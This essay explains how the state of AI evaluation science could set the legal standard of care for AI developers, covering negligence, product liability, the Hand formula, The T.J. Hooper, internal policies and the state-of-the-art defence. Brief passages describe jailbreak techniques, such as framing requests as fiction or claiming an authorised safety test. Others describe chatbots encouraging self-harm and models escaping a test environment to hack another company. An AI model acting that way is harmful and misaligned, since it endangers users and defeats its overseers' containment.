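# How the state of AI evaluation science sets the legal standard of care

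## What is a standard of care, and what is an AI evaluation?

The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of anyone whose conduct could hurt other people, and courts judge a defendant's conduct against it. A driver who reads messages at the wheel falls below the standard and has to pay for any crash this causes. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run evaluations before they release a model to find out, for example, whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or whether it encourages suicidal users to harm themselves.

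AI evaluations bear on the standard of care when an AI system hurts someone and the victim sues the company that built it. Testing is a large part of the care a developer can take, so a court deciding whether the developer was careful enough will probably consider which tests existed at the time, how well they worked, and who was using them. Its decision would then depend partly on the state of evaluation science, which is still young.

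American common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, already applies to AI developers. Tort law, the part that deals with injury and compensation, covers a new technology without any new statute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI companies, like everyone else, owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. The details differ among the fifty states, and there is little precedent. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes influential summaries of American law, announced a project on AI liability. The project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said then that there was not yet enough case law to restate (American Law Institute, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). More suits have been filed since, but no court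 is known to have ruled on what testing reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models.

### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff must show that each of four things is more likely than not true: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm.

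A duty of care is seldom hard to establish when the harm is physical, but it is more limited for other kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer has no negligence claim under current law, which imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, and it is where evaluations matter most. The standard is objective. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the law would hold an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert alike to what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would know, so ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. Choi adds that this modeller need not adopt cutting-edge research, especially where it is not yet well established in practice. A jury usually decides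 whether the defendant met the standard, with little guidance. California's standard instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, which takes more than showing that the model did the damage. If the alleged breach is a failure to test, the plaintiff must show that testing would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have fixed it, added a safeguard or held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that this will be difficult to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of breach is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if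 an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

The law also excludes liability for harm that is too remote or that nobody could have foreseen, a limit called proximate cause. A developer might invoke this limit by blaming the model as an unpredictable actor that came between the company and the victim. Choi finds this argument weak because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls.

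Harm, the last element, usually means bodily injury or damage to property. If a company recklessly releases a dangerous model but causes no harm, no one can sue it for negligence.

### Product liability and its three kinds of defect

Strict liability drops the question of care. The defendant pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Product liability, the law that governs commercial sellers of goods, began as a strict regime and still carries the name, though much of it has drifted back towards negligence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, sorts defects into three categories and gives each its own legal test:

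- **Manufacturing defect:** the individual item departs from its intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack in it.
- **Design defect:** the whole product line has a flaw. Plaintiffs often prove it by pointing to a safer design that was feasible when the defendant sold the product.
- **Warning defect:** the product comes with inadequate instructions or warnings.

The maker's care is irrelevant when the claim is over a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle. Design and warning claims are closer to negligence, because a court has to weigh the risk against the cost of doing better. Lawyers still argue over how much a plaintiff must show. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, an open legal textbook, the Restatement drew controversy because it seemed to require proof of a reasonable alternative design rather than treating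 one as a form of evidence. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, which can be a stricter test for the maker.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a chatbot urging a teenager to kill himself would count as a manufacturing defect, since the flaw is present throughout the product line. A design claim fits better, and a plaintiff who has to describe a safer design will need evidence about how developers train and test models. Evaluations would therefore remain relevant in court even after a move from negligence to product liability.

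Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that the most common answer for software appeared to be no, except where it formed part of a physical object. A year later, the federal trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product when it ruled on a motion to dismiss. Even if other courts follow, product liability covers only things that a company distributes commercially. It would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, or one that thieves copy from the developer's servers, whereas negligence can cover both.

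### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to define reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull, and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody told their crews it was leaking because the bargee, the man employed to look after the barge, had been ashore for twenty-one hours.

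Was the barge's owner careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*., reviewed a century of similar cases and found no general rule. The owner's duty, he wrote, depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failure to take a precaution is negligent when

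B < P × L.

A storm or a crowded harbour raises the expected harm. In the burden of keeping a bargee aboard, Hand counted the man's freedom as well as his wages, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that he must go ashore sometimes. The court held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for his absence. The owner had not done so and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and suggested that the custom of the harbour might settle that.

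The current Restatement expresses Hand's three variables in words. The passage reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* lists the primary factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Juries rarely see Hand's formula. It is more useful as a description of what judges and lawyers think they are weighing, and Perry (2024) reports that on the predominant view the aim is to encourage efficient conduct.

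Deciding whether to take one more precaution means comparing its cost with the expected harm it prevents. In an example with invented numbers, a developer is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion harm. An extra round of testing would cost $5 million and expose faults that the developer would then fix, cutting the chance to 0.6%.

| | Without the extra testing | With it |
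|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the extra testing | none | $5 million |

The testing saves $8 million in expectation and costs $5 million, so under the formula a developer who omits it is negligent. The testing breaks even if it lowers the chance of harm by a quarter of a percentage point. If the same tests lowered the chance only to 0.8%, they would save $4 million, and the developer could omit them without being negligent under the formula. The result therefore depends largely on how many real dangers the tests catch.

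When the possible loss is enormous, the formula can require very expensive precautions. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing among three safety regimes to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would cause $200 billion in harm. A $10 million regime cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, a $50 million regime cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million regime cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan uses this example to discuss companies too small to pay for the harm they cause, but it also illustrates Hand's formula. Moving from the $50 million regime to the $200 million one costs another $150 million and removes $800 million of expected harm, so on these numbers reasonable care means choosing the most expensive regime.

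Real cases are less clear, partly because B is hard to determine. Precautions can hurt people too, and Perry finds exceptionally few signs that judges are willing to count that harm. This problem would come up quickly with AI, because a safeguard that makes a chatbot refuse questions about drug doses protects some users but leaves others without information they need.

### How a developer tests a model before release

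Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually tell from the code what it is supposed to do. A current AI model is a vast array of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts until the model performs well. Because nobody writes down the model's behaviour in advance, the developer has to test it to find out how it behaves, and the main methods test different aspects of the model.

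Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when asked. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its biological evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In June 2026, it reported that one of its models had crossed that threshold. These tests can underestimate a model, because a little more training or extra software around it can raise its performance well above what the developer saw. Ramakrishnan notes that the best ways to draw out an ability may be discovered only after release.

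Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do unprompted or under pressure. To test for suicide risk, a developer might simulate many conversations with a distressed user and count how often the model says something harmful. Most of the evaluation work companies have disclosed is about catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies committed later to testing for child safety and mental health, although many of the first lawsuits involve harms in those areas.

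In red-teaming, testers try to make the system behave harmfully to find its faults before someone else does. To get past the model's safeguards, they may put a dangerous request inside a fictional story or claim to be carrying out an authorised safety test.

Interpretability checks examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. A researcher might look for internal activity that accompanies deception, even when the reply seems innocent. This work generally requires the model's weights, which outsiders who can only send it questions do not have.

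The developer then usually publishes some of the results in a report, often called a system card, and decides what to do with the model. It can keep the weights and sell access, which lets it monitor users and correct faults later. It can post the weights online for anyone to download and modify, which it can't undo. Or it can start with a few trusted users. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model with exceptional hacking abilities from the public and gave it first to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure. Two months later it released a similarly capable model to the public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

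Testing an AI model is itself conduct that requires care. Van der Merwe and colleagues' 2024 article describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a capability assessment, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's systems.

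### The three parts a test plays in court

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers. The model encourages self-harm in 20 of them. The developer records the result and releases the model unchanged. A distressed teenager dies after the model encourages self-harm in a real conversation, and the parents sue.

Testing is itself a precaution, so the developer will offer its 10,000 test conversations as proof of care. The parents may answer that a careful company would also have tested conversations lasting weeks. If the developer had run no tests, the parents would make that the centre of their case. Litigants already make arguments like these. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In its answer, OpenAI says it tested the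 model thoroughly, including for users' mental health.

The result is also a record of what the developer knew. Here the 20 bad conversations help the parents, because the company can no longer claim that it was unaware of the danger. Ramakrishnan points out that records of careful testing are evidence both of diligence and of awareness of the risk. That awareness can expose the company to punitive damages, which a court may add to compensation when a defendant consciously disregarded a serious danger.

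The result is an estimate of P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula. Twenty in 10,000 is 0.2%. If the model has a million such conversations a year, that rate implies about 2,000 in which it encourages self-harm, and the burden of almost any workable safeguard looks small by comparison. A rate of zero would help the developer, at least if the simulated teenagers behaved like real ones. Both sides would need expert witnesses to argue that point, which concerns the quality of the evaluation.

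## Does following industry practice protect a developer?

In most American negligence cases, following industry custom (what firms in a trade ordinarily do) is useful evidence for the defendant but not a complete defence. A developer can tell the jury that it ran the same tests as its competitors, but the jury may still decide that the whole industry tests too little.

In *Texas and Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it. In 1899, a conductor had ordered a brakeman named Behymer onto the roofs of freight cars that everyone involved knew were icy. The engine stopped suddenly, and Behymer fell between the cars. The railway wanted the trial judge to rule that its liability depended on whether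 the crew had handled the train in the usual way. The judge instead asked the jury whether the crew had used ordinary care. The jury found for Behymer, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

### The T.J. Hooper

The better-known case is about weather forecasts. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and the last barge in each tow began to leak. The pumps failed on both barges, which sank after their crews had got off.

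A government station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and on 8 March it predicted strengthening easterly winds. Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia on the same afternoon, and all four took shelter at the breakwater. Three of their masters testified at the trial that they had received weather reports by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received none. Each carried a radio that belonged to its master, including a home-made one on the *Montrose*, but neither worked properly.

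The owners of the coal sued. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, relied heavily on custom in holding that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply working radio receivers. One of the tug owner's witnesses had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios. Coxe concluded that their use was almost universal, even though many of the sets belonged to the tugs' masters.

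Learned Hand upheld the result on appeal in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) but disagreed that carrying radios was customary. He found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. The lack of a custom did not excuse the owner, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Hand wrote that courts must in the end decide what care requires, and that some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." He also weighed the precaution much as he would fifteen years later in *Carroll Towing*. A receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained, and it protected barges that stretched half a mile behind the tug and could barely manoeuvre.

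The decision is narrower than its most famous lines suggest. The court's formal holding was that the tugs were unseaworthy, though later courts have applied its reasoning to negligence in general. Hand also did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed, because he thought there was "no custom at all", as some tugs had radios and some did not. Where some operators had thought a device necessary, he wrote, the court could at least say that they were right and the others too slack. Hand and Coxe disagreed partly because Coxe counted the tugs that carried a radio, while Hand counted the owners who supplied one. Accounts of the case often omit this distinction. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on documentation and liability in AI development, describes going without a radio as common practice. That may be true of the owners, but it contradicts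 the testimony about the tugs.

Even so, Hand's broad statement became the law. The case-law site Go Syfert counts 381 citations of the opinion across 89 courts. The American Law Institute adopted the same position in section 13 of its current Restatement. Under that section, compliance with custom is evidence that conduct "is not negligent but does not preclude a finding of negligence," as quoted in *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, a chapter of an open casebook on H2O. Likewise, if a defendant departed from custom in a way that increased the risk, the jury may treat that as evidence of negligence but need not find negligence. Custom here includes standards that private organisations publish and recommendations from government agencies.

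### What courts do with industry standards today

A survey suggests that courts still follow this approach in technology cases. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near the word "liability", read the results, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. Most of the cases they describe involve physical objects such as ladders, forklifts, cars and power lines. They conclude that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability.

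Courts typically admit an industry standard and tell the jury to weigh it with the other evidence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia found standards from the International Organization for Standardization trustworthy enough to put before a jury, but would not instruct jurors that violating one was automatically a breach. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), New York's highest court let a jury consider the widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors. Such evidence can badly hurt a defendant because it shows that the precaution existed and that others found it practical.

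Some courts and legislatures depart from the pattern, in both directions:

- Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023) that a manufacturer may not use compliance with industry standards to defend a product's design under strict liability. The court reasoned that such evidence draws attention to the maker's conduct and away from the product.
- A Michigan statute went the other way for drugs that the federal regulator had approved, and made approval a nearly complete defence.
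- Compliance can also protect a company from punitive damages even when it does not defeat the claim. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal court rejected punitive damages against a forklift maker that had complied with industry and workplace safety standards.

Standards also affect which experts may testify. A judge can exclude an expert whose method seems unreliable, and can more easily admit one who carefully applies a recognised standard than one who offers a personal opinion. Hurwitz and Lu expect this to be the main early use of AI standards in court. For example, an expert might compare a developer's testing with the voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. Kierans and colleagues argue that such voluntary frameworks already have legal force through tort law. The survey supports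 a weaker claim, that a plaintiff can use the framework as evidence but courts are unlikely to treat it as a rule.

Hurwitz and Lu say that their survey sample is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical work. They give no count to support "almost never", and reported decisions leave out most cases that settle. They also disclose that they used ChatGPT extensively. They gave it their case summaries and outlines, asked it to look for further patterns and draft the two central parts of the article, and then revised the draft. They also asked it whether it was inventing anything and told it to find a false citation.

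Some errors remain in the article's footnotes. One cites a Michigan case called *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which appears to combine two cases from Pennsylvania and New York that the article cites elsewhere. Another attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's *Hooper* opinion, which does not contain it. Anyone relying on a particular case from the survey should therefore look it up. The central finding is more reliable, because it agrees with the Restatement and with precedent going back to *Behymer*.

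### The case for deferring to custom

Some scholars think courts should give custom more weight. Richard Epstein, a law professor and the best-known critic of *Hooper*, argued in *The Path to The T.J. Hooper* (1992) that custom should be conclusive evidence of due care when the injured party and the defendant had a contract with each other, unless the contract said otherwise. He also thought Hand had the facts wrong, because witnesses testified that most tugs carried radios.

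The argument rests on repeated bargaining among coal shippers, barge owners and tug owners. If radios prevent cargo losses worth more than the radios cost, shippers will pay extra for tugs that have them, and tugs without them will lose business. A practice that survives this process probably reflects what the precaution is worth to the people who pay for it and benefit from it. A judge or jury knows much less about the trade and sees only the voyage that ended badly, which makes almost any missing precaution look like an obvious mistake.

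Epstein did not extend the argument to strangers, and many of the people AI could hurt are strangers to the developer. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon never had a chance to bargain over how the developer tested its model. Suppose a test costs $5 million and prevents $2 million of expected losses to paying customers and $20 million to everyone else. Customers would not pay enough to cover the cost, so every firm might skip the test. Under Hand's formula, the whole $22 million counts, so skipping the test is negligent however many firms skip it.

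Ordinary users are in between. They have a contract with the developer, but a teenager who signs up for a chatbot knows nothing about its failure rate in long conversations and cannot negotiate over the testing. Kierans and colleagues add that AI companies disclose little about their safety practices and that competition pushes them to put capabilities ahead of safety. Both make market pressure less likely to produce a careful custom. Epstein's argument is more persuasive for a bank or hospital system that buys access to a model, has its own experts and can write testing requirements into the contract.

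### Why doctors get different treatment

Medicine is the main exception to the rule in *Hooper*. Medical custom traditionally sets the standard of care, whereas custom in other trades is only evidence of that standard. A patient who sues usually needs another doctor to testify about what competent doctors do and how the defendant fell short. Under the traditional rule, the jury may not decide that the profession as a whole is too lax, although courts have occasionally done so, most famously in the glaucoma case *Helling v. Carey* (1974).

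The exception for doctors is narrowing. In 2024 the American Law Institute finished a new Restatement of medical malpractice. According to *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas law school, the standard under section 5 of the Restatement is what a reasonable physician would do, and customary practice informs that standard but does not determine it. This brings the rule for doctors closer to the one for tugboats.

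AI developers have one good argument for claiming the older and more generous treatment given to doctors, which is that jurors can't easily judge how someone should train or test a frontier model, just as they can't easily judge a surgical technique. But doctors also need a licence, and the profession can discipline them or end their careers. Hurwitz and Lu point out that no comparable body governs AI engineers, and they found no strong parallel to medical deference in their cases. They think courts may therefore be more willing to conclude that the young AI industry has lagged behind.

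One of the two reasons for deference can apply without the other. Medical device companies sometimes send representatives into the operating room to advise surgeons. A representative may know more about the device than anyone else present but has no medical licence, and Hurwitz and Lu find it hard to say which standard should apply. AI developers similarly have expertise that outsiders lack but no professional regulator. The exception seems unlikely to cover them, particularly since the American Law Institute is narrowing it for doctors.

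Legal pressure has sometimes shaped medical customs too. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 American courts were admitting X-ray images as evidence, over objections from doctors who thought juries would misread them. Surgeons were advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only for their own protection. The practice soon became standard, and courts that later deferred to it were following a custom that litigation had helped create.

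### When a company breaks its own rules

A developer's internal policies are another possible measure of reasonable care. A company might require two weeks of testing before every release, then release a model after only one week. A plaintiff will say that the company broke its own safety rule. Courts are wary of this argument because accepting it would leave a company that writes an ambitious policy worse off than one that writes none.

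American states treat a defendant's internal policies differently. In New York's *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006), a woman who tripped over a child seated in a cinema aisle relied on the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. USLAW's *internal policies the manage risk without raising standards of care* explains that the court said internal rules may be evidence of whether a defendant used reasonable care. But a judge must exclude a rule that demands more than reasonable care. Florida courts hold that such policies do not set the standard. JD Supra's *Policies Alone Fall Short* quotes a Florida court that found K-Mart had violated its own policy but still held that the community sets the standard of care.

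A Texas court went further in *Fulgham*, holding that a company's policies were no evidence of the standard of care. Another JD Supra article pairs that case with *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), in which Indiana's Supreme Court treated a manual's rules for mopping up spills as the company's subjective view of what it should do, whereas the legal test is objective. Hurwitz and Lu, however, cite a Massachusetts decision to support the point that departing from one's own safety practice can be evidence of negligence when the departure increases the risk.

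Internal documents can also prove that a company knew about a danger, even where they do not set the standard of care. An opinion on FindLaw from a New York case concerns a bunk bed with no guardrail. It repeats the state's rule about overly demanding policies but concludes that the claim should go ahead, citing testimony that maintenance staff knew unguarded top bunks were dangerous and fitted rails to the ones people were going to use. A developer's testing policy could similarly prove that it knew about a danger if the policy explains which failures the tests are meant to catch.

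Unlike a store manual, an AI developer's published safety framework is a statement to the public. A plaintiff could argue that publishing it created a duty to follow it. This argument usually requires proof that someone relied on the promise or that the developer's conduct increased the risk. Hurwitz and Lu describe a court rejecting the argument in litigation over genetically modified corn. A misrepresentation claim may be more promising. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court allowed expert opinion that a company had advertised compliance with a technical standard without testing for it. A developer that advertises a safety test it did not run could face a similar claim, even if reasonable care did not require the test.

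### Do frontier laboratories have a custom?

Custom normally has authority because it reflects what many people have learned by trying many things over a long time. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they have published safety frameworks only since September 2023. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that a new AI custom would reflect much learning of this kind, and they ask what "industry practice" means when a handful of firms may set it.

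The best evidence of agreement is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

| Element of the framework | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
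| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations that aim to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The companies agree least on testing. All twelve promise some safeguards, but five make no commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities, and an evaluation that doesn't do so can miss a danger. Whether the industry appears to have a common practice therefore depends heavily on which companies are compared. A plaintiff could cite the six that include all nine elements (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft), while a defendant could cite all twelve to argue that the industry has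 not settled on a common practice.

The same heading can also cover quite different commitments. For biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is whether the model's help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. Microsoft grades models from low to critical using qualitative descriptions, while xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks. Two companies could follow their own policies and still reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

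Most of the frameworks focus on catastrophic misuse. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common risks in METR's comparison. Its summary of the risks each policy covers has no entry for suicide or users' mental health. In a case like the one over Adam Raine's death, the frameworks would therefore provide little evidence of what the industry ordinarily tests for. Both sides would need evidence of how other chatbot companies test conversations with distressed users.

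All of this concerns what companies have written down, but legal custom is what they actually do. The wording is also sometimes loose. For example, xAI's framework lists procedures the company "may utilize". There is much less evidence of actual practice. Anthropic's staged release of its hacking-capable model in 2026 shows that one company did restrict a release over a dangerous capability. The Raine family's allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety evaluation, if true, would show that a company departed from its own plan. Neither example establishes what the industry ordinarily does. A plaintiff can demand the defendant's test records during a lawsuit, but competitors are likely to resist handing over theirs.

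California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Because these companies now publish partly to obey the statute, publication is weaker evidence of what they would consider prudent without it.

A finding that frontier developers had no custom would not necessarily help the defendant. Hand thought the tugs had no custom either, and he said the operators who had radios were right. A plaintiff could likewise argue that the seven companies committed to drawing out full capabilities are right and the other five too slack. But Hand had good evidence that radios were cheap and reliable and that the forecasts would have sent both tugs into harbour. The plaintiff would need comparable evidence about the missing evaluation. A defendant that had promised to run a test would not gain much from the promise if it never ran the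 test or ran it badly, since the tugs' owner in *Hooper* lost even though both tugs had radios on board.

Developers could try to create a clearer custom by agreeing on one, but agreements between competitors carry their own legal risk. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

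The suit so far only alleges wrongdoing, and it concerns the pace of development, not a shared test. An agreement to run the same biological evaluation would restrict competition far less than an agreement to slow down. An agreement that nobody releases a model until it passes would be harder to defend, because it could delay products that customers want. A company that independently adopts a competitor's published method takes much less risk, because this part of antitrust law applies to agreements, not imitation.

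## When is an unknown risk a defence in the United States?

A developer that can't rely on industry custom may have a stronger defence if nobody could have known about the danger when it released the model. In most states, this defeats a claim that the developer failed to warn. But the defence applies only if an expert would not have known about the danger either and reasonable testing would not have revealed it.

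A negligence claim over an unforeseeable danger fails. The question is harder under strict product liability because the maker's care is in principle irrelevant. During the 1980s and 1990s, American courts disagreed over whether a company should pay for dangers that scientists had not yet discovered, mostly in cases about asbestos, drugs and medical devices. The argument that it should not pay is one form of the state-of-the-art defence.

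### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers use "state of the art" to mean several things. Comment d to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) lists three: what firms in the industry customarily do, the safest technology in commercial use, and the cutting edge of scientific knowledge. *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (Ausness 2012) found that courts have also applied the phrase to standards written by private bodies and to government regulations.

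The three meanings can lead to different answers in the same case. Suppose a companion chatbot tells some users to stop taking their prescribed medicines, but only after about three weeks of daily conversation. One user stops taking her epilepsy drug and dies in a seizure, and her family sues.

Most developers, including the defendant, test conversations of up to 50 messages, so the defendant kept up with the state of the art if custom is the standard. One competitor simulates conversations lasting a week. The defendant's testing fell short of that technology, but a week-long test would also have missed the fault. A university group has published a way to simulate months of conversation in an afternoon. No company has adopted it, but applying it to this model would have revealed the harmful advice. If scientific knowledge is the standard, the danger was discoverable, and the defendant cannot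 claim that it was unknowable.

### Was a safer design possible?

Texas distinguished custom from technology in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973, Samuel Bailey's bass boat hit a partly submerged stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running and the boat circled back. The propeller killed him, either then or when he first fell. His family sued the dealer, Boatland, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out.

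In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1980, the trial jury had heard conflicting evidence about whether a kill switch was feasible when Boatland sold the boat in March 1973. Racing boats had used various kill switches for thirty years. In January 1973, the inventor George Horton had applied for a patent on a simple version, a cord linking the driver to a device over the ignition key. His design required no technical breakthrough, but he kept it secret until he obtained the patent in 1974, and the boat's manufacturer had not heard of kill switches before 1974 or 1975. The jury did not find the boat defective.

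An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought evidence about the lack of kill switches was relevant only to whether Boatland had been careful. The Supreme Court reinstated the original judgment. It distinguished custom from the state of the art, which it defined as the "technological environment" at the time of manufacture. This includes scientific knowledge, cost and the difficulty of putting an idea into production. The jury could use evidence of the state of the art to judge whether a safer boat had been feasible, but it was not a defence in itself. Boatland had no right to a separate jury finding on whether it had complied with the state of the art.

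The dissent in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* objected that a manufacturer might have been able to fit kill switches even if a dealer could not buy them. If the switches were unavailable only because of manufacturers' customs, then admitting evidence of their unavailability let manufacturers set their own standard. The same problem could arise if a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model shows that it could not buy a safer model, because the firm that trained the model might have been able to make one.

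Comment d partly answers the objection. If the defendant's design was the safest in use, the plaintiff may find it hard to prove that a better one was practical. But the plaintiff can still win with expert evidence that one was, even if no manufacturer had adopted it or considered it for commercial use. In Texas the plaintiff must now prove that a safer alternative existed, according to CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources*. The family of the woman with epilepsy would therefore need an expert to describe a training method or safeguard that was practical at release and would probably have prevented the harmful advice.

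### The manufacturer as expert

*Boatland* was about whether a precaution was available. In the asbestos cases, the manufacturers said they had not known about the danger.

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation in Texas from 1936 until asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him in 1969. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against companies that had made the insulation and failed to warn him properly. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert in their field. They must keep up with research on their products and test the products themselves instead of waiting for others to report a danger, and they must put in more effort where the danger is greater.

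A company that ran no tests cannot defend itself by saying it did not know of a risk that testing would have revealed. This matters particularly for AI because outsiders can rarely study a model before its release. A developer that only reads published research will learn about other models, and perhaps about its own earlier ones, but not about the one it is preparing to sell.

### New Jersey refuses the defence, then restores it

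In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to allow the defence at all. The plaintiffs were workers with asbestos-related diseases and the families of workers who had died. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s, and the plaintiffs said the products had carried no warnings before the 1960s. The manufacturers replied that American doctors had not recognised a hazard to users of asbestos insulation until the 1960s, and that people had previously thought the danger was limited to workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed much more dust. A federal judge in Texas had concluded that the industry could be said to have known of the danger by the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed that the manufacturers' account was true and still ruled unanimously against them.

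Justice Pashman reasoned that strict liability concerns the safety of the product, regardless of what its maker knew. Asbestos sold without a warning was unsafe even if nobody knew of the danger. Following the legal scholar Page Keeton, he asked why a company must pay for a danger that only "some genius" could have discovered, but not for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered. The court also thought that a product's price should include the cost of the injuries it causes, and that manufacturers and their customers should bear that cost instead of the victims.

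Pashman also argued that manufacturers should not escape liability by spending too little on safety research, since what science can discover depends partly on how much industry spends. This argument applies closely to evaluation science. Ausness objects that manufacturers often have limited control over technical progress. Many advances depend on work in other fields, which liability in one industry will not speed up.

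The court also doubted that juries could decide what had been "knowable." A danger was knowable if a scientist could have discovered it with the research and tests available at the time, even if none had. Experts would have to speculate about what could have been discovered in a particular year. If the industry had underinvested in safety, they would also have to estimate what it would have learned by spending enough.

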